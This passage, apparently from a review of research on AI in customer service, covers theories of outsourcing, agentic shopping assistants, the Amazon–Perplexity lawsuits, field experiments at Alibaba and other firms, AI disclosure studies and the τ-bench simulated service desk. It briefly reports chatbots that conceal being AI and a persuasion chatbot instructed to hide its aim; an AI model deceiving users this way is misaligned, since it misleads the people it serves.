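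Refunding the boots might involve four providers: an AI company, a payment company, a courier and a warehouse. With b and d equal to 1 and γ equal to 0.5, checking costs 2 if none of the results have to agree. If half of them do, because the shop should pay only after the parcel has come back, checking costs 10. Klein and Wieczorek conclude that firms can split up work that mostly involves reading data or making changes that are easy to undo, but should keep tightly linked records together.

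Where the conditions hold, the theory predicts a "headless" firm. Its customers and staff use a single conversational interface, and specialised AI agents from many competing companies do the work. A thin layer of standards and rules connects the interface to the agents. The prediction applies to fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and medicine, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. In stable fields, such as routine transaction processing, the theory predicts that AI will produce larger firms.

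It isn't clear which kind of field customer service is, because a returns policy changes rarely but the AI that applies it changes every few months. The most plausible reading may be that a shop keeps its rules and buys its AI from a specialist. Klein and Wieczorek also note that AI makes it cheaper for a firm to write its own small programs instead of renting them, which would bring some work back in-house.

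Their theory has little evidence behind it yet, and they offer only anecdotes. They propose two tests: as the number of providers grows, the cost of adding another provider and the coordination cost per task should both stay about the same. They also founded Mantix, which builds software for this kind of firm.

### Someone has to answer for the result

Hydari and Muzaffar agree that AI makes it cheaper to assemble a service from outside parts, but they argue that responsibility does not always move with the work. They distinguish where a user makes a request from where somebody keeps the evidence, reviews the decision and answers for it. AI can easily move requests to another company and leave those responsibilities where they were.

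Whether a firm can hand over both depends on how much it costs to check the output and whether another company can take over responsibility for it. If checking is expensive or no other company can take over responsibility, the firm should keep control of the evidence and the final decision.

An outside AI agent could tell customers where a parcel is, since the courier's data shows at once whether the answer is right. For the boots, the shop might let an outside agent collect the complaint and photograph but decide on the refund in its own system. Hydari and Muzaffar call this a dual-track strategy. A password reset takes little work, but an outsider should not control it, because a vendor that lets an intruder into the firm's network cannot easily undo the damage.

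The argument still leaves room for outsourcing, because a firm can hire a provider to answer calls and remain responsible to its customers. A vendor can also sell a guarantee, and Hydari and Muzaffar recognise that this makes responsibility easier to transfer. In the earlier cost example, wrong closures cost the firm an average of $1.20 a case, so a vendor could charge $1.50 more a case and pay for every mistake. But it could not bring back a customer who had left for good or take the firm's place in front of a regulator.

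Hydari and Muzaffar developed the theory with examples such as audits, legal work and clinical decisions, where a result that nobody can defend is worthless. They have not tested it on data. A $180 refund needs much less justification, so accountability probably restrains a shoe shop less than it does a bank that freezes accounts or a human resources office that refuses sick leave.

They also suggest that specialists take a risk if they give up their own user interfaces. A shared standard determines how an AI agent calls a specialist's service, but not which specialist it calls. The firm that runs the agent users talk to can rank the specialists, replace one with another or start doing the job itself.

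### When the customer sends an AI assistant

That AI agent need not belong to the firm. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which each customer has a software "assistant agent" that deals directly with firms' software "service agents".

In the boots example, the customer's assistant would already have the order confirmation and the returns policy. It could ask for a photograph of the sole, send it to the shop and claim a refund under the 90-day rule, so the shop would have no chance to reply that the 30-day period is over. If the shop's AI agent gave a wrong answer, the assistant would ask again, whereas 8 of 100 customers in the earlier example gave up after the AI agent failed them. Firms could no longer save money by making their staff hard to reach, and every assistant might ask for a goodwill credit that few customers used to know about.

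When Rothschild and colleagues wrote, few products worked like this. Some firms had AI agents, such as Amazon's Rufus, that answered only on the firm's own site. General assistants from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft could book a table or order food, but mostly by clicking through websites as a person would. This limited them to requests that a web form allowed, and it risked conflict with websites that depend on advertising to people.

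Rothschild and colleagues distinguish unscripted communication, which depends on technology, from unrestricted communication, which depends on who controls the market. Two assistants may be able to talk to each other while their owners forbid it. In a closed network, or "walled garden", a large company decides which AI agents may take part, much as an app store does. In March 2025, for example, Meta gave businesses free AI agents that only users of its own platforms could reach. The company running such a network can keep out fraudsters, help customers find good services and insure them against mistakes, but it can also charge high fees.

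In an open "web of agents", any assistant could deal with any firm, as any browser can open any website. This would increase competition, but companies and governments would have to agree on standards, and customers would need ways to tell honest firms from dishonest ones. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) notes that AI agents have standard protocols for using tools, paying and proving identity, but none for deciding who gets a scarce item, such as the last pair of boots in a popular size.

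Middlemen who earn their fees mainly by making buyers and sellers use the same format have the most to lose. Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable all earn fees partly this way. If assistants can read any seller's offer and negotiate directly, a shared format is worth much less. Customers will still want middlemen to help them find products, check sellers, settle disputes and sell insurance. But assistants can easily compare many middlemen, so even those that provide these services may earn less. By the same reasoning, an outsourcing provider that only passes information between a customer and a database has more to lose than one that settles disputes.

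Advertising would change too, since an assistant can consider far more products than a person has time to. Sellers might then pay for a higher place in the assistant's ranking, and honest feedback from customers would become more valuable. Rothschild and colleagues work at Microsoft, and they name it as one of the companies well placed to run a closed network.

### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon has gone to court to keep one such assistant out. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon.

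Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to give the assistant a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to CX Dive, Amazon said the assistant endangered customers' data and gave them worse service. Perplexity replied that people have a right to an assistant that acts for them, just as they have a right to hire an employee.

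In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from Amazon's store. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold and then cancelled it on 4 August. The hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that "whoever" means a person and that the assistant is a tool, so the user accesses Amazon's computers. They also feared that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals simply for using an AI browser.

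Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in a delivery address, and Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges relied on the fact that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, and did not choose between the comparisons. They wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." An assistant that logs in from its maker's servers might therefore lose a similar case.

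On 10 September the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to change the result (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. The complaint accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relies on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The dispute was therefore still open in late September 2026.

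Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that it cannot see passwords. Amazon compares shopping assistants to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The headline of TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's assistants as well. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

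Contract law may help Amazon more, because the August ruling left it free to enforce its terms of service. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban. Amazon's position is more awkward because the message Muse's users see refers to conditions that Amazon's customers have accepted, so the party that broke the contract may be a customer Amazon wants to keep.

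A shop could use the same terms or technical blocks against an assistant that logs in to return a pair of boots. But the assistant could then email the shop, and the shop would find it hard to tell that the customer had not written the email.

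## Field experiments in which AI assists service workers

Whether AI is profitable depends partly on how much it changes what a service worker can do. Researchers have measured this most carefully where AI assists workers rather than replacing them. They compare workers who have the AI with workers who don't, as both serve real customers. The comparison is most reliable when workers get the AI at random.

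### A software company's support desk

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 service workers and 3 million chats at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. About nine in ten of the workers were outside the United States, mostly in the Philippines. They gave technical support on matters such as payroll, taxes and account access, and a chat took about 40 minutes.

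The AI followed each chat and suggested replies that only the worker could see, along with links to technical documents. It ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which the tool's maker had trained further on the company's past chats. The technology is now outdated, since current models can handle many requests from start to finish.

The company had a limited budget for the tool, and only two people ran the three-hour training sessions. Workers on the same team therefore got access at different times, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. The researchers compared how each worker changed after getting the tool with how workers without it changed over the same months.

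Workers with AI resolved 24% more issues per hour than those without it, after adjusting only for month and location. But the workers who got the tool had already been better than the others. Once Brynjolfsson and colleagues also adjusted for each worker's own record and growing experience, the gain was 15%, from 1.97 issues an hour to about 2.27. An earlier pilot gave about half of 50 workers access at random, with similar results, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group. Older articles may quote gains of 14% on average and 34% for novices, which come from the 2023 draft.

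Most of the gain came from speed. The average chat was 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers could handle more chats at once. The share of chats resolved rose only 1.3 points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance. Customers' survey answers did not change.

### How AI spread the best workers' habits

The effect varied widely between workers. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Workers in their first month gained about 0.7 issues an hour, and those with more than a year's experience gained nothing. New workers who had the AI from the start were resolving 2.5 issues an hour after two months, while others took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

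One explanation is that the AI passed on what the best workers knew. Its maker had given extra weight to their chats in training, so novices got something close to an expert's reply. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found several signs of this. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the messages of the most and least skilled workers rose from 0.55 to 0.61 with AI, and the less skilled workers' writing changed more. However, the topics of the chats may also have changed, which would affect the score.

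Software outages made it possible to test whether workers had learned from the AI or were only copying its suggestions, since those who were only copying should have slowed down as soon as the suggestions stopped. During outages, workers who had used the AI for a few months still handled chats faster than they had before they got it, while those who had used it for only a month were hardly faster. The benefit appeared only among workers who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start. Outages were rare, so these estimates are rough.

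The tool helped most with moderately rare problems, where it cut the length of chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common ones. Even novices can handle common problems such as password resets, and the AI had too few examples of the rarest problems to help much with them.

Customers also wrote in a friendlier tone to workers with AI, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter, from about 6% of chats. Among workers with less than six months' experience, the share who left fell by about 10 percentage points, from 25%. The evidence on departures is weaker than the evidence on productivity, because a person leaves only once, so the researchers could not compare workers with their own past. The company may also have given the tool to people it expected to stay. But the effect could be valuable in an industry where, by one estimate, 60% of workers leave each year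 and replacing each one costs an American firm $10,000 to $20,000.

Two measures of quality, resolutions and customer satisfaction, fell slightly for the most skilled workers. These workers also increasingly followed the AI's suggestions. This could become a problem for the AI, which was trained on their chats and would have fewer original answers to train on.

### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba ran a larger, randomised experiment on Taobao. For four weeks in January and February 2024, it gave 2,895 service workers the assistant described earlier, which suggests a diagnosis and a solution, and withheld it from 3,045 others. All of them had been in the job for less than a year. Ni and colleagues analysed 2.56 million chats from those four weeks and the four weeks before.

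On an average day, workers with access to the assistant used a suggestion in 29% of their chats. About 18% never used one, and 6% used one in every chat. Comparing users directly with non-users would be misleading, because workers with low ratings and slow chats used the assistant more.

Ni and colleagues instead compared all workers who had access with all who did not, then divided the difference by the extra use that access caused. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points and use by 22.8 percentage points, so the estimated effect of going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat is 0.042 / 0.228, or 0.184 points. This assumes that access affects customers only through the suggestions. As a check, the researchers looked at workers who had access but never used it, and found that those workers' results did not change.

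| Outcome | Average | Effect of having the assistant | Effect of using it in every chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of the chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

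Access to the assistant saved only about three seconds in identifying the problem and five seconds over the whole chat, so not every service desk can expect a 15% gain. Taobao's chats are short and follow standard procedures, and much of the time is spent waiting for customers, sellers or approvals, which suggested messages cannot speed up. In the software company's 40-minute chats, workers spent most of the time finding out what was wrong, and suggestions help with that.

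### Satisfied customers and solved problems

Taobao's customers gave higher ratings to workers who had the assistant, but came back with the same problem just as often. The experiment was large enough to show that using the assistant in every chat is unlikely to cut repeat contact from 38% by more than about two percentage points.

The higher ratings probably reflect a better conversation. Workers who used the assistant replied 5.5% faster over the whole chat. They also sent more messages for each one they received, even at the end of the chat, when the assistant was no longer making suggestions. Customers had to do less, sending more short replies such as "okay", writing shorter messages and uploading fewer pictures.

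However, the assistant did not change Alibaba's procedures for refunds and exchanges or workers' authority to approve them. In the boot shop, the $180 refund would still need a supervisor's approval. If the shop refused it, the customer might rate the chat well but still write again the next day.

The two measures also come from different customers at different times. Taobao asks for a rating when the chat ends, before many customers know whether their refund will arrive, and only about 15% of chats get a rating. Repeat contact is measured for every chat over the following three days. A firm that judged the assistant by ratings alone would think it solved more problems. If it used only repeat contact, it would miss a real improvement for customers. A better language model might improve the conversation further, but it wouldn't reduce repeat contacts caused by a firm's rules.

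### Why the best workers got worse

Ni and colleagues also divided workers into fifths by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. The table gives the effects of having the assistant. "None" means that the difference could easily be due to chance.

| Workers by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used the assistant | Length of chat | Customer rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
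| Lowest fifth | 39% | −5.7% | +0.81 | None |
| Second fifth | 25% | None | +0.19 | None |
| Middle fifth | 22% | −2.3% | +0.08 | None |
| Fourth fifth | 18% | None | None | None |
| Top fifth | 18% | None | −0.28 | +0.9 points |

The researchers think the assistant disrupted how the best workers handled several chats at once. A Taobao worker has two or three chats open at a time. Among the top fifth of workers, using the assistant increased the time spent away from a given chat by about 27%, although that estimate is only weakly significant. In about half of these absences, the worker was diagnosing a problem in another customer's chat. Replies were 9% slower overall, and the delays came in the later stages of the chat. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, but repeat contacts after that hardly changed. The customers may have come back because the worker had left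 them waiting or ended the chat too soon.

Ni and colleagues found little support for other explanations. The best workers received suggestions about as accurate as everyone else's, and they relied on them less than the lowest fifth of workers did. They didn't take longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and they handled no more chats than similar workers without the assistant. Even so, the researchers describe the evidence as consistent with disruption, not as proof of it.

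Part of the result may come from how the study grouped workers. It ranked them on an average of about 37 ratings each, so some reached the top fifth partly by luck and would have slipped back without AI. Some in the lowest fifth would likewise have recovered. The researchers could remove these shifts by comparing workers with others in the same fifth who had no assistant. But the adjustments they list are for each worker, each day and changing conditions such as the number of chats a worker had open, not for each group's own trend, and the estimates appear to still include the shifts. In the lowest fifth, the ratings of workers with the assistant rose by 0.80 and the estimated effect is 0.81, so none of the rise is attributed to the recovery one would expect without AI.

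The size of the top group's decline is also hard to believe. These workers used the assistant in only 18% of their chats, so their average rating would have fallen by 0.28 stars only if each use lowered the chat's rating by about one and a half stars out of five. A small decline is more plausible, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that quality fell slightly among the best workers at the software company.

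### Other field studies

Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School studied an assistant that suggested replies to 138 service workers in more than 250,000 conversations. They published the results in 2026, but the data are from December 2020 to November 2021. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, workers replied 22% faster with the assistant, and customers' messages became more positive. New workers gained as much from the assistant as from nearly five months of experience.

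The mood of customers with repeat complaints barely improved, even though workers replied quickly. Many of these complaints came from problems in the company's operations, such as repeated delivery failures, which nobody could solve in a chat. This fits the Taobao result. Fast replies could even do harm when a chatbot had just failed the customer, because some customers thought they were still talking to a machine. In those cases, a slower reply improved their mood.

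Every worker in the study eventually got the assistant, so the comparison depends on the order in which they got it. *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* reports that workers' experience, speed and workload did not predict when they got access. That is reassuring, but a test with only 138 workers could miss a modest difference. For example, people who worked only on chat got the assistant about 29 days earlier on average, a gap that could be due to chance.

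*Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, by Zhang and Narayandas, examines workers' mood at a meal delivery company. AI improved the mood of people who worked only on chat but worsened it for those who also worked in other channels. The researchers attribute the decline to workers getting used to AI's help on chat and then finding work without it harder. Firms that give an AI assistant to only part of their service desk might see the same effect.

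AI can also help service workers by improving their coaching between calls. *How AI-Augmented Training Improves Worker Productivity* (Fouarge, Fregin and colleagues, 2025) studies the call centre of a large European financial company. Its trainers used to pick three calls per worker to discuss in regular coaching sessions. In 2023, the company gave the trainers of two of its five teams an AI system that analysed every call. Calls became about a minute (9–10%) shorter, with a fall of 17% for newer workers and 7% for longer-serving ones. Newer workers put callers on hold less, while experienced ones spoke more concisely. Because only two teams got the system, a local change in either could have affected the result, though the effects were similar when the researchers changed the comparison group.

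All these studies found that newer or weaker workers gained most, but who gains depends on how the firm uses AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI screened out uninterested customers and passed the rest to workers. Lower-skilled workers took longer to complete their tasks because the AI left them with the harder cases. The review concludes that AI favours novices when it works alongside people and experts when it takes over part of the work.

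*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test that comes close to replacement. The researchers work for T-Tech, which uses the system in its own customer service. The software first learned from recordings of workers' clicks and messages, then suggested actions for workers to accept or correct. In the last stage, it carried out the actions it was confident about and handed the rest to a worker.

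T-Tech compared groups of about 15,000 customers. Workers spent 139 seconds per customer with the system, 39% less than the 227 seconds they spent without it, and the system completed 45% of sessions without help. Workers who rated the results without knowing which group they came from found no difference in correctness. In a separate comparison, letting the system finish a case without a worker's confirmation cut the time from 188 to 150 seconds, so part of the saving came from removing the worker's check rather than from better advice. T-Tech ran the test on its own product and did not measure whether customers came back.

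### More cases or fewer people

A 15% gain in productivity could affect workers very differently depending on how many issues customers bring. Suppose 100 service workers each resolve two issues an hour, or 200 in total. After the gain, they can resolve 230. If customers still bring 200 an hour, the firm needs only 87 workers. If they bring 210, it needs about 91. If faster service encourages them to bring 230, it needs all 100.

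In a similar calculation, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that the software company could handle the same number of issues with 12% fewer hours of work. But they point out that better service could bring in more requests. Firms may also need people to test the AI and correct its suggestions. One manager told the researchers that some call centres already gave this work to their best staff.

The European call centre offers a little evidence on demand. Its workers did not handle more calls per day on average, because they could only answer the calls that came in, but they did handle more at busy times. The company could use the time saved for other work, such as emails, or employ fewer people, but the study does not show which it did. The study also followed the centre for less than a year, so customers had little time to change their habits.

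The other experiments cannot answer the question either, because they measure what happens to a worker who gets AI while the firm, its rules and its prices stay the same. They compare workers with AI to colleagues without it at the same firm, so they miss anything that affects both groups. If the software company had stopped hiring because its staff had become more productive, the estimated gain would still have been 15%. At a turnover rate of 60% a year, a firm with 100 workers could cut 13 jobs in about three months by not replacing people who leave.

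The effect on pay is also unknown. Managers at the software company estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20–40% of workers' take-home pay, so faster workers may have earned more at first, but firms often raise targets when too many people meet them. If novices perform as well after two months as they used to after eight or more, a firm also has less reason to pay for experience. In the earlier cost example, a 15% gain would save a firm about 78 cents on a $6 case before it paid for the software, and none of these studies shows how much of that workers would receive.

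Firms also change quickly. Alibaba gave the assistant to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended. By August 2024, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, it was running another experiment in which 302 workers supervised an AI agent that talked directly to customers.

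## Experiments in which AI deals with people directly

When AI talks to customers itself, no service worker is there to catch its mistakes. The firm's gain also depends on whether customers would otherwise have reached a skilled worker or nobody. One company has tested AI in both cases.

### Seven uses of AI on a shopping platform

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments by a company that runs a large online shopping platform with customers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company tried AI in seven parts of its business. It randomly chose which customers got the AI version or, in the test of advertisements, which products did.

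| Part of the business | Without AI | With AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | An AI agent answered | Sales +16.3% |
| Search | Basic translation of the customer's words | AI translated what the customer meant | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Text by people, or none | AI added a description | Sales +2.1% |
| Messages to customers' phones | About 2,000 messages by staff | AI wrote 2.7 million versions | Sales +1.6%, could be chance |
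| Titles of Google advertisements | Sellers' own titles | AI rewrote them | Sales −4.5%, could be chance |
| Disputed card payments | Sellers, then outsourced workers | Sellers, then an AI agent | Success rate +15% |
| Live chat with non-English speakers | Filipino workers writing in English | The same workers, with AI translation | Satisfaction +5.2% |

Only the test of disputed payments had an AI agent take over cases from service workers. In these disputes, customers ask their bank to take money back from a seller. Sellers ignored more than half of them. Three to five outsourced workers then stepped in, but they had time to answer only a few properly and used a standard text for the rest, so the test mostly compared the AI agent with that text.

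AI also replaced human writing in the phone messages and the advertisements, and sales did not clearly change in either test. The advertising model had no special training, and Fang and colleagues suspect that it left out words that shoppers search for. In the chat test, AI assisted workers without replacing them, and in search it improved on older software. The AI product descriptions often filled a gap, since nearly half of the platform's own products had little or no text. The largest gain in sales came from using AI to answer shoppers' questions before a purchase, which nobody had been doing.

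The researchers had detailed data for the first five tests. The platform's analysts supplied the other two results without saying whether they could be due to chance. Managers chose the seven uses because they looked promising, so the average use of AI in a shop might do worse. Two of the researchers were consultants to the company during the project, and a third worked there.

### What the firm offered before

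The platform kept its service workers for problems after a purchase. Over two months, 44,614 customers asked a question before buying. Two-thirds of them got the AI agent, and the rest got an automatic message. A little over 7% of those who got the AI agent bought something, compared with about 6% of those who got the automatic message. Buyers in the two groups spent about the same amount each.

The message may have annoyed some customers enough to stop them from buying, which would make the AI agent look better than it was. Fang and colleagues therefore looked at further tests that included service workers. The AI agent's results were comparable to the workers'. When customers could move from the AI agent to a worker, sales were 25% higher than with no service and 11.5% higher than with workers alone, though the evidence for the second figure is weaker.

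If the customers in each test were similar, the last two figures imply that workers alone would raise sales by about 12% over no service (1.25 / 1.115). An AI agent could then raise sales by 16% in a shop that has nobody answering questions, but by only about 4% in a shop that used it to replace its workers. Most of the benefit of replacing workers would therefore have to come from lower costs, and the shop would give up the larger increase in sales from having both.

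The AI agent brought in an extra 27 cents of sales for each customer who asked a question. If the platform keeps a fifth of its sales as profit, it earns about 5 cents per conversation. That is far less than a worker would cost, which may be why nobody answered these questions before. It is also less than the 99 cents Intercom charges for a resolution. A shop selling $180 boots could afford to spend more, since the same rise in the share of buyers would be worth about 47 cents of profit per conversation.

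A persuasive AI agent could also raise sales by misleading people. To check for this, Fang and colleagues tracked the share of orders that customers returned within a year and the share of ratings with four or five stars. Neither got worse in any of the four tests with these data. Returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% with the AI phone messages. The share of high ratings rose by 4.5% with the AI agent, though this rise is only weakly significant. The check is weakest for the AI agent because only about 3,000 customers in that test bought anything, so a modest rise in returns could go unnoticed. The return rate also excludes unhappy customers who keep a cheap product because returning it is too much trouble.

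### Job interviews

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied job interviews, a harder task than answering questions about a product. The interviews were for jobs filled by PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company owned by the outsourcing provider Teleperformance. PSG hires service workers in the Philippines for American and European firms. An interview lasts 10 to 20 minutes and covers up to 14 topics, from working hours to career goals.

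Between March and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 67,056 applications to three groups. An AI interviewed the first group by telephone (40,103 applications), human recruiters interviewed the second (13,557), and applicants in the third could choose between the two (13,396). The AI followed the same guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was AI. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, and decided whether to make an offer.

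Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a recruiter. The AI group was also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The AI did better even though 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to it, and technical problems affected another 7%. In a survey of recruiters, 61% predicted that the AI's interviews would be worse, and only 15% predicted more offers.

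One explanation is that the AI collected more useful information. It covered more topics on average, and its interviews had more of the features that predicted an offer when recruiters did the interviewing. But it was only slightly more thorough, with 42% of its interviews meeting the researchers' standard for being comprehensive, compared with 39% of the recruiters' interviews.

Recruiters may also have been more generous to applicants they had not interviewed themselves. They knew when the AI had done the interview, and they gave those applicants fewer low scores and more medium ones. But if they had only lowered their standards, the additional workers should have left sooner. Instead, among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be employed a month after starting. The later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the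 productivity of the workers hired. A month is a short time, though, in an industry where more than half of the workers may leave within a year.

Speed could also explain part of the gain. Applicants often apply to several recruiters at once, and the AI is always available. The main comparison includes everyone assigned to an interviewer, so an interviewer who loses fewer applicants during the process will look better even if the interviews are no better.

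Of the applicants who could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who picked a person. In a follow-up survey, 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a recruiter, but only 14% of those invited completed the survey. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian cautions that voice AI is probably best suited to structured jobs with many applicants. After the study, he took an unpaid advisory post at the company.

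The AI in this experiment could do little harm by itself, because it gathered facts and a person made the decision. The applicants also wanted the conversation to succeed, as most customers with a question do.

### Debt collection

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that used both people and AI to telephone borrowers who were behind on their payments. The AI could understand speech, answer questions and warn borrowers about the consequences of not paying.

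One of the study's two comparisons of AI and human callers uses the lender's 300-yuan (about $42) limit. The lender left almost all late debts with that much or less outstanding to the AI permanently, while people took over larger ones by the sixth day. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a jump in repayment at the limit measures the effect of the caller. After a month, the value of the money the AI had recovered was lower by 9% of the original overdue amount, and after a year the gap was still about 5%.

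The lender also ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. The AI called half of the borrowers until the fifth day, when people took over, and people called the other half from the start. By day 5, the share of the overdue amount collected was 12 percentage points lower in the AI group. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30, and then hardly changed for the next 11 months.

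Part of the harm lasted, though it was small. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 monthly payments. A call from an inexperienced person reduced repayment too, but that effect disappeared within days. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* found that workers in Alibaba's experiment with AI agents had a similar difficulty when they took over from AI with a frustrated customer.

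Promises may explain part of the gap. In the first call a borrower answered, human callers were 21 percentage points more likely than the AI to get a promise to pay. Borrowers were also more likely to break a promise made to the AI than one made to a person. Choi and colleagues suggest that borrowers feel less obliged to a machine, or less ashamed in front of one. The AI's conversations were also 31 seconds shorter, so it may just have been less persuasive.

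Better AI did not make the human callers more productive. When an upgrade in 2021 helped the AI collect 3 percentage points more by day 5, the people who took over on day 6 collected 3 points less, because the remaining cases were harder. Counting only the wages it saved, the AI did as well as people on small debts and worse on larger ones. Including the cost of recruiting, training and managing people would favor the AI, while including the cost of developing the software would favor people.

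These callers predate ChatGPT, and current AI holds a much better conversation. That may have solved the problem if the cause was mostly clumsy speech, but it might not have if people feel that a promise to a machine doesn't count. The experiment is better evidence about asking customers to pay overdue bills than about giving them refunds.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

People may also react badly just because they know the caller is a machine. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, tested this with sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same. The loss was smaller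 if the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had used AI before.

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) found a much smaller effect in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*. A chatbot at YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform for truck drivers, telephoned 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if it said at the start that it was a chatbot. Adding filler words and interjections to make it sound more human raised the response rate by more than 5%, and performance improved even when the chatbot also identified itself. A firm could therefore follow a disclosure rule and still make it easy for people to forget that they are talking to a chatbot.

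In August 2026, a European Union rule took effect that requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The week before, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an experiment with 1,500 British adults, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). Each person talked to a chatbot that argued for a political policy, and rated their support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. Support rose by practically the same amount whether the chatbot had no label (12.6 points) or a prominent label saying that the content came from AI (13.1 points).

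People learned nothing new from the label, since 98–99% of participants in every group said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, and they thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot.

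These results fit together if disclosure matters only when it gives people information they did not have. The customers in 2019 probably thought a person was calling, while someone who opens a chat window on a shop's website in 2026 expects AI. If so, labelling the boot shop's agent as AI would change little, but telling customers that it has instructions to offer a voucher before it mentions a refund might change a lot.

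But the British participants had to exchange at least two messages with the chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether a label makes people leave. On a service line, losing callers this way may be the main risk. In the interview experiment, where the AI always identified itself, 5% of applicants left. *Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a preregistered trial that studies this risk on service calls. Some callers hear an extra sentence explaining why the firm uses AI, and the researchers measure how many hang up or transfer to a person.

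Wider research suggests that customers' first reactions to automated service matter less than its results. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) combined 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in *Automated Versus Human Agents* and concluded that customers may be sceptical of automated service but value its performance.

### Simulated service desks

Field experiments take months, and the AI they test is usually out of date by the time researchers publish the results. Developers therefore also test AI agents on simulated service desks, which can score a new model in hours. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design that later tests have followed. The AI agent gets a written policy, such as the rules for returns, and tools that read and change a database of orders. A second language model plays the customer, following a short description of who the customer is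 and what they want.

The test has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. At the end of each conversation, a program compares the database with the state it should be in. The AI agent fails if, for example, it exchanged two items when the customer was entitled to exchange only one. The agent must also tell the customer certain facts, which the program checks by searching for exact pieces of text (*Lost in Simulation*, 2026).

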